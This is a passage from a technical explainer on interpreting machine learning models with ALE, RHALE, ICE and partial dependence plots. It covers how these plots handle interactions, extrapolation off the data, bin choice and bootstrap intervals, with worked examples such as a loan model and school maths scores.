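The average of X₁² is 1, because X₁ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Subtracting the mean of g₁ therefore removes x_min and leaves

$$\mathrm{ALE}_1(x_1) = \frac{\rho}{2}\left(x_1^2 - 1\right)$$

The 2016 preprint of Apley's paper prints this result without the factor 1/2, but the Apley revision of 2019 includes it.

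With ρ = 0.8, the ALE curve is a parabola that rises from −0.4 at x₁ = 0 to 1.2 at x₁ = 2, and with ρ = 0 it is flat. The PD curve is flat for any correlation because it averages x₁x₂ over all values of x₂, whose mean is zero. The model is the same in each case, so if its ALE curves for two groups of customers have different shapes, the cause may be a different correlation between the features.

The slope for a particular row is x₂, which neither curve shows. Among rows with the same x₁, this slope has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²), which is 1 without correlation and 0.6 when ρ = 0.8. At x₁ = 0 the ALE curve is flat in both cases, but a row with x₂ = 2 has a slope of 2. Apley calls it largely academic which curve is better for this function, because a strong interaction has to be examined directly.

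### Spread bands in RHALE

*RHALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues, 2023), short for robust and heterogeneity-aware ALE, adds the spread of local effects to the plot. Given a model, a dataset and one feature, it calculates the average and standard deviation of the slopes in each bin. The upper panel of the plot shows the ALE curve with a shaded band around it. The lower panel shows each bin's average slope and standard deviation, along with a violin plot, which shows the distribution of individual rows' slopes. RHALE also chooses the bins automatically.

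One example in the RHALE paper uses 100 rows from the simulated function of Goldstein and colleagues, where the slopes for X₂ average 0, with a standard deviation of 5. RHALE estimates both accurately, and the violin plot shows most slopes near −5 and 5. With 20 equal-width bins of about five rows each, the estimates are far from the true values.

A second test has two nearly equal features and a third, independent one that interacts with the first. The true standard deviation of the first feature's slopes is 0.5. RHALE estimates it correctly, but the ICE curves misrepresent the spread because they change the first feature while holding the nearly equal second one fixed.

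Gkolemis and colleagues also trained a neural network on 15,639 rows of Californian housing data. The slopes varied more for latitude than for median income, but moving north still lowered the predicted price for almost all rows, and a higher median income raised it. Slopes can therefore vary widely without having opposite signs.

The standard deviations in the lower panel are more useful for finding instability than the shaded band. RHALE calculates the band's width at a given point by multiplying each bin's standard deviation by the bin's width, squaring the results, adding them up from the left and taking the square root. For X₂, with a standard deviation of 5 everywhere, this gives 10 at the right-hand end if there is one bin, but only 2.2 if there are 20. This calculation treats a row's effects in neighbouring bins as unrelated, although a row that slopes upwards in one bin does so in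 all of them. The band can therefore narrow just because there are more bins.

### Faster estimates from derivatives

RHALE takes its slopes from an earlier method, differential ALE (DALE), which Gkolemis, Dalamagas and Diou introduced in 2022. DALE takes a differentiable model, such as a neural network, and computes the partial derivative at each row's actual position. It then averages the derivatives within bins of equal width, multiplies each average by the bin width and accumulates the results:

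$$\hat g_j(x) = \Delta x \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in \text{bin } k} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x_i)$$

The output is still an ALE curve. DALE does not move any rows, so it can use wide bins without creating unrealistic cases. It also computes each derivative only once, so if the analyst changes the bins, DALE regroups the stored values without running the model again. RHALE uses this to compare many possible sets of bins. According to Gkolemis and colleagues, RHALE's search takes a couple of seconds for up to about 100 bins, regardless of the size of the dataset.

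This faster approach works poorly when a model has jumps, because a derivative measures the slope at a point and misses a jump next to it. For the loan model, the derivative with respect to income is zero for every applicant who does not earn exactly $3,000 or $3,020. DALE would draw a flat line, and RHALE would add a band of zero width.

The same thing happens in the *RHALE* paper. X₃ triggers the cliff in the function from Goldstein and colleagues, but its plot shows an average of zero and a spread of zero. Gkolemis and colleagues attribute the whole interaction to X₂ and take the plot as confirmation that X₃ is unrelated to the output. The original differences between bin edges would have given a standard deviation of about 5.8 in the bin around zero. An analyst looking for cliffs should calculate the spread from those differences even if the model is differentiable, because a neural network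 can have a slope so steep and narrow that no row lies on it.

Derivatives can also exaggerate the spread. If f = x² and a bin runs from 0 to 1, the slopes range from 0 to 2 depending on where each row lies, and for evenly spread rows their standard deviation is 0.58. Yet there is no interaction, and the difference between the edges is 1 for every row. Gkolemis and colleagues prove that the estimated variance in a bin includes this extra variance whenever the average slope changes within the bin, which is one reason their method searches for bins with nearly constant slopes.

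### Second-order ALE: two features at once

A wide spread shows that a feature interacts with something, but it doesn't identify the other feature. Apley's second-order ALE examines one pair of features. It divides their ranges into a grid of rectangular cells and, for each row, runs the model at the four corners of the row's cell. With edges z_{k−1} and z_k for the first feature and w_{m−1} and w_m for the second, it computes

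$$\left[f(z_k, w_m) - f(z_{k-1}, w_m)\right] - \left[f(z_k, w_{m-1}) - f(z_{k-1}, w_{m-1})\right]$$

where the row's other features keep their own values. This is the amount by which the effect of the first feature changes as the second one moves across the cell. The method averages these amounts within each cell, accumulates them in both directions and subtracts the ALE main effects of the resulting surface. It returns a surface that contains only the interaction.

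In the loan model, one cell runs from $2,900 to $3,100 in income and from 0.35 to 0.45 in debt ratio. Across this income range, the prediction falls by 0.22 at the higher debt ratio and by 0.12 at the lower one. The difference, −0.10, is the contribution of the second tree's combined rule.

Second-order ALE also shows the cliff in the function from Goldstein and colleagues. For every row in a cell that contains X₃ = 0, the difference is 10 times the cell's width in X₂. These differences are all positive, so they can't cancel. The finished surface equals −5x₂ where X₃ is negative and 5x₂ elsewhere. At X₂ = 0.8, it has the jump of 8 that neither single-feature curve shows.

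For the product x₁x₂, the second-order surface is x₁x₂ − ρ(x₁² + x₂²)/2. Adding the two main effects and the mean prediction, ρ, to it gives exactly x₁x₂. The sum would not equal x₁x₂ if the main effects lacked the factor 1/2.

Apley's main example with real data is the neural network for bike rentals. The interaction between hour of the day and weather ranges from about −50 to +60 rentals an hour, almost as wide a range as the main effect of the weather. Bad weather reduces rentals most during the morning and evening rush hours. Around midnight, the interaction surface rises as the weather gets worse because bad weather reduces rentals by less than average at that hour. The rise doesn't mean that people prefer cycling in the rain, since worse weather lowers the prediction at every hour once Apley adds the main effects.

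A second-order ALE surface takes 4n predictions, while a PD surface takes K²n, or 625 times as many when K is 50. In the bike example, the ALE surface took less than a second and the PD surface took about eight minutes. Checking every pair of features is still a lot of work, because 28 features form 378 pairs. With 500 rows, those pairs would require 756,000 predictions and produce too many plots to read.

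Many cells also contain no data. A 50 by 50 grid has 2,500 cells, so 500 rows leave at least 2,000 of them empty. The 2016 preprint fills an empty cell with the average from the nearest cell that has data. It also advises against plotting the differences without accumulating them, because differencing amplifies the discontinuities of tree models and makes the plot hard to read. This amplification is useful for finding discontinuities, and a plot of the unaccumulated differences has the added advantage that empty cells can stay blank.

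Finally, the surface is still an average. If a model predicts x₁x₂x₃ and x₃ is independent of the others with a mean of zero, the second-order surface for x₁ and x₂ is flat.

### Splitting the data into similar groups

GADGET (Herbinger and colleagues, 2024) searches for groups of rows in which a feature has similar effects. *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a tree-based algorithm that divides the feature space into regions to reduce the heterogeneity of local effects. It takes the local effects and the values of the other features, and returns a set of regions with a separate effect curve for each.

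In the bin with local effects of −1, −1, +1 and +1, a split that separates the negative effects from the positive ones gives two groups with ALE steps of −1 and +1 and no spread within either. For the simulated function, splitting at X₃ = 0 separates the slopes of −5 from those of 5. A split can be more useful than a band because it shows which cases are affected. In the loan model, the split would be at a debt ratio of 0.4, so the analyst would know which applicants to check near $3,020.

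Regions work less well when an interaction changes gradually. If f = x₁x₂ and x₂ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the slopes along x₁ have a standard deviation of 0.58. Splitting at x₂ = 0 reduces this to 0.29 in each half, and four equal regions reduce it to 0.14. It never reaches zero, and every split leaves fewer rows per curve. Heiß and colleagues illustrate this problem using REPID, an earlier method that similarly splits ICE curves into regions. On an invented model of electricity demand, REPID clearly separates weekdays from weekends but fails to capture a continuous interaction between the hour and the temperature.

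### Modelling the local effects themselves

SAILS, short for surrogate-based analysis of interactions via local effect smooths, is designed to describe such continuous interactions. For one feature of interest, it divides each row's local effect by the width of its bin to get a slope. In each bin, it then fits a generalised additive model (GAM), which predicts the slope as a sum of smooth curves, one for each other feature.

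For example, the slope of x₁³ + x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂ along x₁ is 3x₁² + 0.5x₂. Among rows with the same x₁, only 0.5x₂ varies, so the GAM should fit a straight line for x₂ and no effect for any other feature. If the line is the same in every bin, the interaction is linear in x₁. If its shape stays the same but its size changes, the interaction is a product of one function of x₁ and one function of x₂. SAILS returns a list of interacting features, a category for each interaction and a plot of its form.

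The method checks whether a feature interacts by running a significance test on the feature's smooth curve in each bin and combining the results. Heiß and colleagues treat the combined value as a rule of thumb, with a threshold of 0.05. It is not a true p-value because the local effects come straight from the model and lack the random noise the test assumes.

The main simulations by Heiß and colleagues have nine features, of which five interact with x₁ and three have no influence on the outcome. They drew 1,000 rows in each of 30 repetitions and computed the local effects from the true function. With independent features and interactions between pairs only, SAILS detected the right features with very few false positives and categorised all the interactions correctly. When features were correlated, it also correctly found no interaction for a feature that had no influence but a correlation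 of about 0.85 with x₁. Another feature with the same correlation did interact, but SAILS could not test whether the interaction was a product because no reference value occurred in every bin. When the function also contained interactions among three features, the test for products became unreliable, even for features that were not part of those interactions.

Heiß and colleagues then applied SAILS to a tree ensemble that predicts hourly electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco, and explained 92% of the variance in the test data. They found that solar radiation, the feature of interest, interacts with all six other features. The interaction with wind speed came closest to a product, with a score of 0.889, just below the threshold of 0.9. The interaction with temperature adds to predicted demand when radiation and temperature are both low, which could reflect lighting and heating, and when both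 are high, which could reflect cooling.

The GAMs explained 96% of the variation in local effects on average. Heiß and colleagues suggest that the remaining 4% may come from interactions among three or more features or from the steps in the tree ensemble's predictions. Smooth curves tend to round off sharp changes, and in the simulations they fit poorly at a point where the true interaction has a kink. The rows whose local effects differ most from the GAM's estimates are therefore a good place to look for instability, and their ICE curves would show whether they lie near a sharp jump in the prediction.

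## When a curve leaves the data

Only the dot on an ICE curve represents a real case. At any other point, the altered row may describe a case that could not exist. *TWICE* (2026), a study of wages, gives the example of a young worker with long tenure. An ICE curve for tenure could give a 22-year-old 30 years with the same employer, and a PD curve would include that prediction in its average. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that checking the effect of pregnancy this way means making predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

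A large share of the rows can be unrealistic. In Apley's example of 200 points near the line x₂ = x₁, both features have added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. At x₁ = 0.3, about 95% of real cases would have an x₂ between 0.16 and 0.44, but around 70% of the rows in the PD calculation fall outside that range.

### How models fill the gaps

Outside the data, a model's predictions depend mostly on its type. Linear regression continues its straight line. Hooker and Mentch prove that each of its ICE curves has a slope equal to the feature's coefficient, however strongly the features are correlated. This extrapolation works well if the true relationship is close to linear.

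Away from the training data, a tree still predicts the average outcome of whichever leaf a point falls in. Suppose the outcome is x₁ + x₂², and all the training rows lie close to x₂ = x₁. A tree that splits only on x₂ might put the rows with x₂ around 0.9 into one leaf. Their x₁ is also about 0.9, so their average outcome is about 1.71. The same leaf covers the point (0.2, 0.9), so the tree predicts about 1.71 there, although the correct value is 1.01. A tree that splits only on x₁ would predict about 0.24 at that point, the outcome of the rows near (0.2, 0.2), even though both trees could be accurate on every training row.

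Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest on 200 points with two features, x₁ and x₂, whose correlation was 0.9. Only x₁ affected the outcome. The forest's predictions depended almost entirely on x₁ near the data, but they also changed with x₂ in the corners of the feature space that had no data. An ICE curve for x₂ would slope in those corners even though x₂ has no effect on the outcome.

Neural networks are harder to predict. In another simulation where the true function was linear, Hooker and Mentch found that the PD curves of neural networks varied more from one training sample to the next when two features were correlated. The networks' ICE curves were far from the true straight lines even after averaging over 50 simulations.

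### Apley's two simulations

Apley tested how much this matters for PD and ALE curves. In the first simulation, the outcome is exactly x₁ + x₂² for the 200 points near the line. Apley grew a large tree and pruned it to 100 leaves, about the best size by cross-validation, which tests a model on rows left out of the fitting. Each leaf holds only two rows on average, but because the outcome has no noise, a large tree does little harm near the data.

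The PD curve for x₁ was much too high at low values, because the tree overestimated the outcome in the empty corner where x₁ is low and x₂ is high. The PD curve for x₂ was too low at low values, because the tree underestimated the outcome in the opposite corner. A tree that splits mainly on x₂ would make both errors. The ALE curves were close to the true straight line for x₁ and the true parabola for x₂.

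The second simulation adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the outcome and replaces the tree with a neural network that has ten hidden units. Apley drew 50 new samples of 200 points and refitted the network on each with the same settings. In cross-validation, the networks explained between 96.5% and 97.5% of the variance, close to the theoretical maximum of 97.2% given the noise. Both ALE curves stayed close to the truth in all 50 refits. In many of the refits, the PD curves were so inaccurate that Apley considers them of little use for understanding the features' effects.

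Different refits of these networks agree near the line but disagree in the corners, and the networks' accuracy does not reveal this. An analyst who compared only the PD curves would conclude that the model was unstable, without knowing that cases like those in the data get nearly the same prediction from every refit. The ALE curves largely leave out the corners, so comparing only those would hide the fact that an unusual new case could get very different predictions from different refits. To see where the refits disagree, the analyst can draw the ICE curve of the same row for several refits and compare the spread near the dot with the spread further away.

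Even models of the same type, trained on the same data, can differ in this way. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, simulated 2,000 rows from

$$Y = 200 + X_1 - 0.5X_2 + 0.1X_1X_2 + \text{noise}$$

where X₁ has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and X₂ has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. One random forest chose between both features at each split, and the other had to use a single feature picked at random. The table compares how much variance the models explained in the training data with their mean squared error over a grid that covers the whole feature space, including the empty corners.

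| Model | Variance explained, correlation −0.9 | Grid error, correlation −0.9 | Variance explained, correlation 0 | Grid error, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with interaction | 96.2% | 0.04 | 97.5% | 0.04 |
| Linear, without interaction | 94.4% | 29.3 | 96.9% | 28.5 |
| Forest, choice of both features | 95.3% | 133.4 | 96.8% | 31.9 |
| Forest, one random feature | 95.3% | 336.4 | 96.7% | 84.1 |

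When the correlation is −0.9, the two forests explain the same share of the variance, but one has 2.5 times the grid error of the other.

ALE can also leave the data if its bins are wide. With a bin from $9,000 to $25,000, ALE changes an applicant's income by up to $16,000 without changing anything else, which could easily produce an unrealistic row.

### An empty quadrant

Goldstein and colleagues built a dataset with a gap to show how ICE plots can reveal extrapolation. The outcome is 10X₁², plus 1 if X₂ is zero or more, plus a little noise. Both features run from −1 to 1. The gap is the quadrant where both features are positive, and the 1,000 rows are spread over the other three.

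Each ICE curve for X₁ from a random forest trained on this data has a dot at its row's own value of X₁. The curves for rows with a negative X₂ have dots along the whole range of X₁. The curves for the other rows have dots only to the left of zero, but they also rise to the right of it, roughly in proportion to X₁². The forest learned this rise from the rows with a negative X₂.

The extrapolation has the right shape here because the true formula contains no interaction, but the data could not have confirmed that. If the outcome in the empty quadrant were always 1, the same 1,000 rows would have been just as likely and would have produced the same forest and curves.

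Goldstein and colleagues found a similar case in real data, with a neural network that predicts tasters' scores for about 5,000 Portuguese white wines. For many low-alcohol wines, the predicted score falls as pH increases and then starts to rise. The rising part has no dots, and the researchers suggest that the network is following the upward trend for wines with more alcohol. Without the dots, an analyst might take this reversal for instability that affects real wines.

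### Which parts of a curve are plausible

The easiest check is to look at the dots, but each curve has only one, so the analyst has to look at the dots of rows with similar values for the other features. If some of those dots lie along a stretch of the axis, predictions there have some support in the data.

A density overlay adds the feature's distribution to the plot. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) recommends comparing PD and ICE plots with a histogram, which shows where predictions rest on few training rows. A histogram reveals the thin tails of a single feature but can miss gaps in combinations of features. In the empty-quadrant example, a third of all rows have a positive X₁, so the histogram would not show that the curves for rows with a positive X₂ enter the empty quadrant. A scatter plot of the two features would show the gap.

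The analyst can also cut each curve to its plausible range. Hooker and Mentch draw their ICE curves solid only where the feature's value is possible given the row's other features. They know this range because they simulated the data. With real data, the analyst could find the 50 applicants most similar to the one plotted and keep the part of the income curve between their lowest and highest incomes. With 28 features, even the most similar applicants may differ a lot, so it makes sense to match on the few features most closely related to income.

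Grömping divides the rows into groups by a feature correlated with the plotted one, then draws a partial dependence (PD) curve for each group over only the range of the plotted feature that occurs in that group. In one example, a random forest predicts the fuel economy of 392 cars. Engine displacement and horsepower have a correlation of 0.90, so she splits the cars into five groups by horsepower. Predicted fuel economy falls steeply with displacement in the least powerful group and is almost flat in the most powerful one.

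She warns against averaging the cut ICE curves into a single curve, because this brings back the bias of attributing the effect of floor area to bedrooms.

A combination can be plausible even if no row in the data has it. In the depression trial mentioned earlier, each patient received either cognitive therapy or medication. Goldstein and colleagues note that switching the treatment in a patient's row estimates how that patient might have responded to the other treatment. It is sensible to ask this even though no patient in the data received both.

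### Reading ICE and ALE curves together

PD and ALE curves have the same shape in any model without interactions, so a difference in shape means the fitted model contains an interaction.

That interaction may exist only where there are no data. The true function in Apley's simulations has no interaction, but the tree predicts as if there were one in the corners that contain no data. An analyst can tell such an artefact from an interaction that the data support by comparing the slopes of the ICE curves close to their dots, among rows with similar values of the feature.

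| Near the dots | Far from the dots | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | Parallel | No interaction |
| Different slopes | Different slopes | Interaction supported by the data |
| Parallel | Different slopes | Interaction that exists only off the data |

ALE's local effects give the same information near the dots. If these effects are similar within each bin but the full ICE curves diverge, the curves diverge in regions away from the data. If the effects differ within a bin and the differences vary with another feature, the model has an interaction near the data, and second-order ALE can show its form.

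This check becomes weaker as the correlation increases. In the earlier example of a model that predicts x₁x₂, a correlation of 0.99 would reduce the standard deviation of the slopes among rows with the same x₁ to 0.14. The interaction is real, but those rows have nearly the same x₂, so their slopes barely differ. Training a different type of model with similar accuracy can help, because an interaction that the data support should appear in both models, while off-data behaviour is likely to change.

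The ICE, PD and ALE curves differ widely in Grömping's less accurate forest with a correlation of −0.9. The dots mostly lie on short stretches where the ICE curves for X₂ rise slightly, and elsewhere the curves fall. The PD curve averages mainly over the falling parts and is almost flat. The ALE curve adds up the changes near the dots and rises clearly in the middle of the range. The true function's slope along X₂ is −0.5 + 0.1X₁, which is positive when X₁ is above 5, as it is in more than 99% of cases. Nearly all of the falling stretches are therefore artefacts.

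Agreement between PD and ALE curves suggests that extrapolation has not distorted the averages much. Apley fitted an ensemble of 6,000 trees to census data on 30,162 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and the PD and ALE plots were nearly identical. But agreement does not rule out interactions or unstable predictions. In the simulated function where X₃ triggers a sudden jump, both averages are flat because opposite jumps cancel. The ICE curves still have to be checked near their dots.

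Interaction scores need the same caution. The H-statistic measures how much of the variation in predictions PD curves cannot explain without an interaction. In the GADGET paper, *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) note that the statistic inherits the extrapolation problem of PD curves. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) gives an example with college data, where the numbers of applications, acceptances and full-time undergraduates are highly correlated. The H-statistic indicates strong interactions between them, but these are likely spurious, according to the paper.

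*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) defends using PD to find interactions, arguing that a genuine interaction still increases the spread of the effects even if extrapolation biases them. A large spread is therefore a reasonable cue to look for an interaction, but it doesn't prove that one exists near the data, since extrapolation alone can produce the spread.

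### The dispute over ALE

Most of the literature favours ALE when features are correlated. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, describe ALE plots as widely adopted and extend them to rank features by importance. *NObSP* (2026) concludes that ALE handles correlated features more appropriately than PD.

Grömping disagrees and calls ALE plots "defective". Her objection applies when features are correlated and also interact, even if the model is perfect. In her simulation, where X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of −0.9, the PD curve for X₂ has a slope of 0.5 everywhere. The ALE curve bends, with a slope of 0.86 at X₂ = 40 and 0.14 at X₂ = 60, although every ICE curve is a straight line. The bend comes from the correlation with X₁, which she thinks should not influence a curve for the effect of X₂.

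The ALE slopes are still correct averages for real cases. Cases with X₂ = 40 have an average X₁ of 13.6, which gives an average slope of −0.5 + 1.36 = 0.86. The PD slope of 0.5 would be right at X₂ = 40 if X₁ and X₂ were unrelated. For input instability, the slope among real cases is again more useful. Grömping's objection does support Apley's warning against reading an ALE curve as the path of a single row.

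She recommends PD plots with ICE curves and dots, and separate curves for groups when features are strongly correlated. If PD takes too long to compute, she suggests approximating the PD curve by shuffling the feature's values between rows and then calculating an ALE curve. Shuffling also brings back the unrealistic combinations of feature values that ALE normally avoids.

For finding unstable predictions, the two approaches overlap more than the dispute suggests, because both rely on how predictions change near the real rows. ICE curves with dots at the observed values show this for individual rows, and ALE local effects show it for all rows with little computation. The PD curve is also worth drawing to see whether it differs from the ALE curve.

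### Do ICE curves assume independent features?

An ICE curve shows exactly what the model would predict for each altered row, whether or not the features are correlated, because the formula f(v, x_{i,∖j}) contains no probability distribution. Correlation affects only whether those rows are realistic. Palar and colleagues make the common claim that PD and ICE rely on the assumption that the input variables are independent, which is not quite right for ICE.

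A PD curve is an exact average of the model's predictions for the altered rows. Independence between features matters if someone reads the curve as the average outcome among people who actually have a given value. *TWICE* points out that the two averages can differ when features such as age and tenure are correlated.

Gkolemis and colleagues show that PD and ICE plots can mislead even when the function is a known formula, so the problem does not come from having too few rows. Every point on their ICE curves is a correct value of the formula, and the curves mislead only about effects among realistic cases.

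Predictions can be unrealistic or inaccurate even when features are independent. In Grömping's simulation with uncorrelated features, both forests still had large errors over the grid because few rows lie near its corners. Goldstein and colleagues note that data becomes sparser as the number of features grows, so many predictions involve extrapolation. But a moderate correlation may cause no trouble. For example, blood pressure tends to rise with age, but there are 50-year-olds with nearly every common blood pressure.

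### When off-data predictions matter

How a model behaves away from its training data matters if it will have to make predictions there. One reason it might have to is drift, a change in the data over time. For example, if employers begin to pay apprentices much more, young applicants with high incomes stop being rare, and a lender's model may have learned little about them.

A new group of customers can have the same effect more suddenly. A lender that starts to accept students may receive applications with low incomes, short credit histories and wealthy guarantors, a combination it has hardly seen before. Grömping warns that flexible models can't be expected to make appropriate predictions for people who are unusual compared with the training data. Disagreement between refits is a useful warning for applicants this far from the old data.

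Falsified inputs are the closest match to the altered rows behind an ICE curve. An applicant who claims to earn $9,000 instead of $2,990 but leaves everything else unchanged creates one of the rows on their own income curve. The row may be far from the training data, but the model will still return a prediction for it. A typing error that adds a zero to the income produces the same kind of row. In these cases, cutting the curve to its plausible range would remove the part that shows how the model responds to such inputs, so the analyst should keep that part and mark it as off-data.

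A jump in a curve is a false alarm if the combination of inputs behind it can never reach the model. For example, a jump at 25 years of tenure on a 22-year-old's curve affects nobody if the application form rejects that entry. If the form accepts it, adding an input check may be more useful than retraining the model, because there are no real cases of this kind to train on.

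## Telling an unstable model from a noisy plot

A jagged curve, or one that changes each time someone redraws it, may come from an unstable model, but it may also come from the choice of bins or from averaging over too few rows. The analyst can find the cause by changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Keep fixed | Likely cause if the curve moves |
|---|---|---|
| Bin edges or grid points | Model and rows | Plotting method |
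| Rows behind the averages | Model and bin edges | Too few rows with too varied effects |
| Training data or random seed | Rows and bin edges | Refit instability |

ICE curves don't need the middle test, because each curve depends only on the model and one row. If an ICE curve is jagged on a fine grid, the model's predictions for that row are jagged. PD and ALE curves average over rows, so they need all three tests.

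### Bin width

Narrow bins make ALE noisier because each one averages over fewer rows. If n rows are spread evenly over K bins, and the slopes of rows in the same bin have a standard deviation of σ, the average slope in a bin has a standard error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{K/n}$$

For X₂ in the simulated function from Goldstein and colleagues, σ is 5 and the true average slope is 0. With 500 rows, the standard error of each bin's average slope is 1.0 with 20 bins and 2.2 with 100 bins. A plot of the separate slopes would look very jagged with 100 bins, although the model's curves for X₂ are straight lines.

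If the model is smooth, much of this noise disappears when the steps are added up. Narrower bins have noisier slopes, but each slope is multiplied by a smaller width, and the two effects roughly cancel. The error at the right-hand end of the curve is about σ/√n times the feature's range, however many bins there are.

Tree models do not benefit from this, because a jump stays the same size however narrow the bin is. Take the ten loan applicants who earn between $2,900 and $3,100, four of whom have a high debt ratio. A single bin gives an ALE step of −0.16. With ten bins of $20 and one applicant in each, the drop of 0.12 at $3,000 is still correct, since it affects everyone. But the drop at $3,020 now depends on a single applicant. It is 0.10 if that person has a high debt ratio and zero otherwise, so the curve falls by either 0.22 or 0.12 in total. The error then shifts the rest of the curve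 relative to the part on the left. In general, if a jump of height J affects a share p of the rows, and the bin holds m rows, the standard error of the step is

$$J\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$$

The error here is 0.049 with one row and 0.015 with ten. A large ensemble can have hundreds of thresholds along one feature, each with an error of this kind.

Wide bins reduce the noise but make sudden jumps look gradual. If 40% of applicants between $2,500 and $3,500 have a high debt ratio, a bin covering that range also has a step of −0.16. The plot would show this step as a slope of −0.016 per $100, a fifth of the slope in the $200 bin. The plot also depends on where the bin edges are, because moving an edge by $10 can shift a tree's entire jump into the neighbouring bin, though it barely changes the steps of a smooth model.

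One solution is to move a wide group of rows across a narrow interval and average the changes in prediction. Setting all ten applicants' incomes to $3,000 and then to $3,020 gives an average change of −0.04. No applicant's income moves by more than $120, so the altered rows stay fairly realistic.

### How RHALE chooses its bins

Gkolemis and colleagues show both problems with 60 rows from a function that follows a sine wave over half of the feature's range and is flat over the other half. Five equal bins are too coarse for the wave, and 50 give very noisy estimates. RHALE uses six bins for the wave and one for the flat half.

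It finds them by minimising a cost:

$$\sum_k \left(1 - \alpha\,\frac{n_k}{n}\right) s_k^2\,\Delta_k$$

Δ_k is the width of bin k, n_k is its number of rows, and s_k² is the variance of the slopes in it. A bin that mixes steep and flat parts of the curve has a high variance, so the search tends to split it. The term in brackets reduces the contribution of bins with many rows. α is usually 0.2, and each bin must hold at least 5% of the rows.

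Suppose the slopes have the same average and variance s² everywhere, and the rows are spread evenly over a range of width R. The total penalty is 0.8s²R for a single bin and 0.9s²R for two equal bins, so RHALE keeps one bin. To search efficiently, it first divides the range into many narrow intervals. It then uses dynamic programming to choose which neighbouring intervals to merge, building the best division of the whole range from the best divisions of its left-hand parts.

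In one test, the effect had five straight pieces with different slopes, and two of the pieces each covered a twentieth of the range. Over 30 samples of 500 rows, RHALE estimated both the average slopes and their spread more accurately than equal-width bins did, however many were used. On the California housing data, with 1,000 rows, its errors were close to those of the best number of equal-width bins, which an analyst would not know in advance.

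RHALE's bin search does not help with tree ensembles. It relies on derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in these models, so every set of bins scores zero and the search has no basis for choosing one. Even for a neural network, the usual minimum bin size allows at most 20 bins, which is coarse for locating an abrupt change in the prediction. For tree models, it is safer to draw the ALE curve with, say, 10, 20 and 40 bins, and check any large step against the ICE curves of nearby rows.

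### Two kinds of bootstrap

Once the bins are settled, the analyst can test how much the curve depends on the data. Okoli (2024), in *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques*, describes two ways to do this for ALE. The first resamples rows and keeps the model fixed:

1. Train the model once and set the bin edges from the full dataset.
2. Draw n rows from the n rows of the data, with replacement.
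3. Compute the ALE curve from the drawn rows, using the original model and bin edges.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 100 times.
5. At each bin edge, mark the range that contains the middle 95% of the curves.

The second version also trains a new model on the rows from each draw, using the same settings, so each curve comes from a different model. Both versions keep the bin edges fixed, because the quantiles differ slightly between draws and the curves would otherwise have no common points to compare.

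The row bootstrap measures how well the rows determine the average effect in this model. It can't detect whether the model has learned a chance pattern. If the loan model dropped everyone's prediction by 0.12 at $3,000 because of a few odd cases in the training data, every resample with rows in that bin would show the same drop.

The refit bootstrap also measures how much the model depends on its training data, so it can reveal refit instability. However, its band also includes variation from averaging over different rows. To isolate the model's contribution, the analyst can use the original rows to compute the curve for every refitted model.

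Plotting each refit's curve as well as the band can reveal cliffs that averaging hides. If every refit has a sudden drop of 0.12, but its position varies evenly between $2,800 and $3,200, the average curve declines by only 0.03 per $100 across that range. A narrow band is no evidence against input instability, since the refits can share a cliff. ALE curves are also centred, so if one refit gave everyone a risk 0.1 higher than another did, their curves would be identical.

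### ALE intervals for 160 schools

Okoli applies the row bootstrap to a random forest that predicts diamond prices. The curves from 100 resamples are very similar to the curve from the full data, so the dataset evidently has enough diamonds to estimate the forest's average effects. But every resample used the same forest, so the result doesn't show whether another forest would produce similar curves.

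In the second example, a GAM predicts the average mathematics score of each of 160 schools. The scores range from 4.24 to 19.7, with a median of 12.9. The row bootstrap gives fairly narrow bands for most features, while the refit bootstrap gives much wider ones. Part of the reason is that this GAM adds up a separate effect for each feature, so all the schools in a bin have the same local effect and resampling them cannot change the bin's ALE step. With the model fixed, the curve can move only if resampling changes its centring or leaves a bin empty.

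The next table gives some of the refit results for the average socio-economic status of a school's students. Okoli centres the curves on the median score, so the values can be read like predicted scores.

| Socio-economic status | Schools in bin | ALE | 95% interval | Width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.188 | 1 | 5.71 | 2.66 to 9.54 | 6.9 |
| −0.792 | 2 | 10.05 | 8.29 to 11.97 | 3.7 |
| −0.591 | 2 | 11.17 | 10.28 to 12.24 | 2.0 |
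| 0.535 | 2 | 14.02 | 13.11 to 14.93 | 1.8 |
| 0.759 | 2 | 15.42 | 13.57 to 18.01 | 4.4 |
| 0.831 | 1 | 14.61 | 12.07 to 16.32 | 4.2 |

The general rise is well supported, since the intervals at −0.591 and 0.535 don't overlap. The ends are much less certain. The curve turns down at the highest status, but that last step is based on one school, and the interval there is more than four points wide. At the other end, all the refits predict that the poorest school will score below the median, but their estimates of how far below differ by almost seven points.

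The bins are also very narrow. The feature has 97 distinct values and the software gives each one its own bin, which leaves fewer than two schools per bin on average. A resample of 160 schools misses any given school 37% of the time, so a bin with one school is often empty. The curve there then depends partly on how the software fills the gap. With 100 refits, the ends of a 95% interval also depend on only the two or three most extreme curves on each side.

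Okoli's most useful check is to add a feature made of random numbers, which has nothing to do with mathematics. On average over the refits, its ALE curve ranged from 1.37 points below the median to 1.55 above. Okoli chose the random seed because it produced an interesting case, so these figures may not be typical, but they show that noise can produce a curve covering nearly three points in a dataset of this size. The curve for socio-economic status ranged from 6.80 below to 2.60 above. The difference between Catholic schools (13.30) and public schools (12.61) is too small to stand out from this noise, and their intervals overlap.

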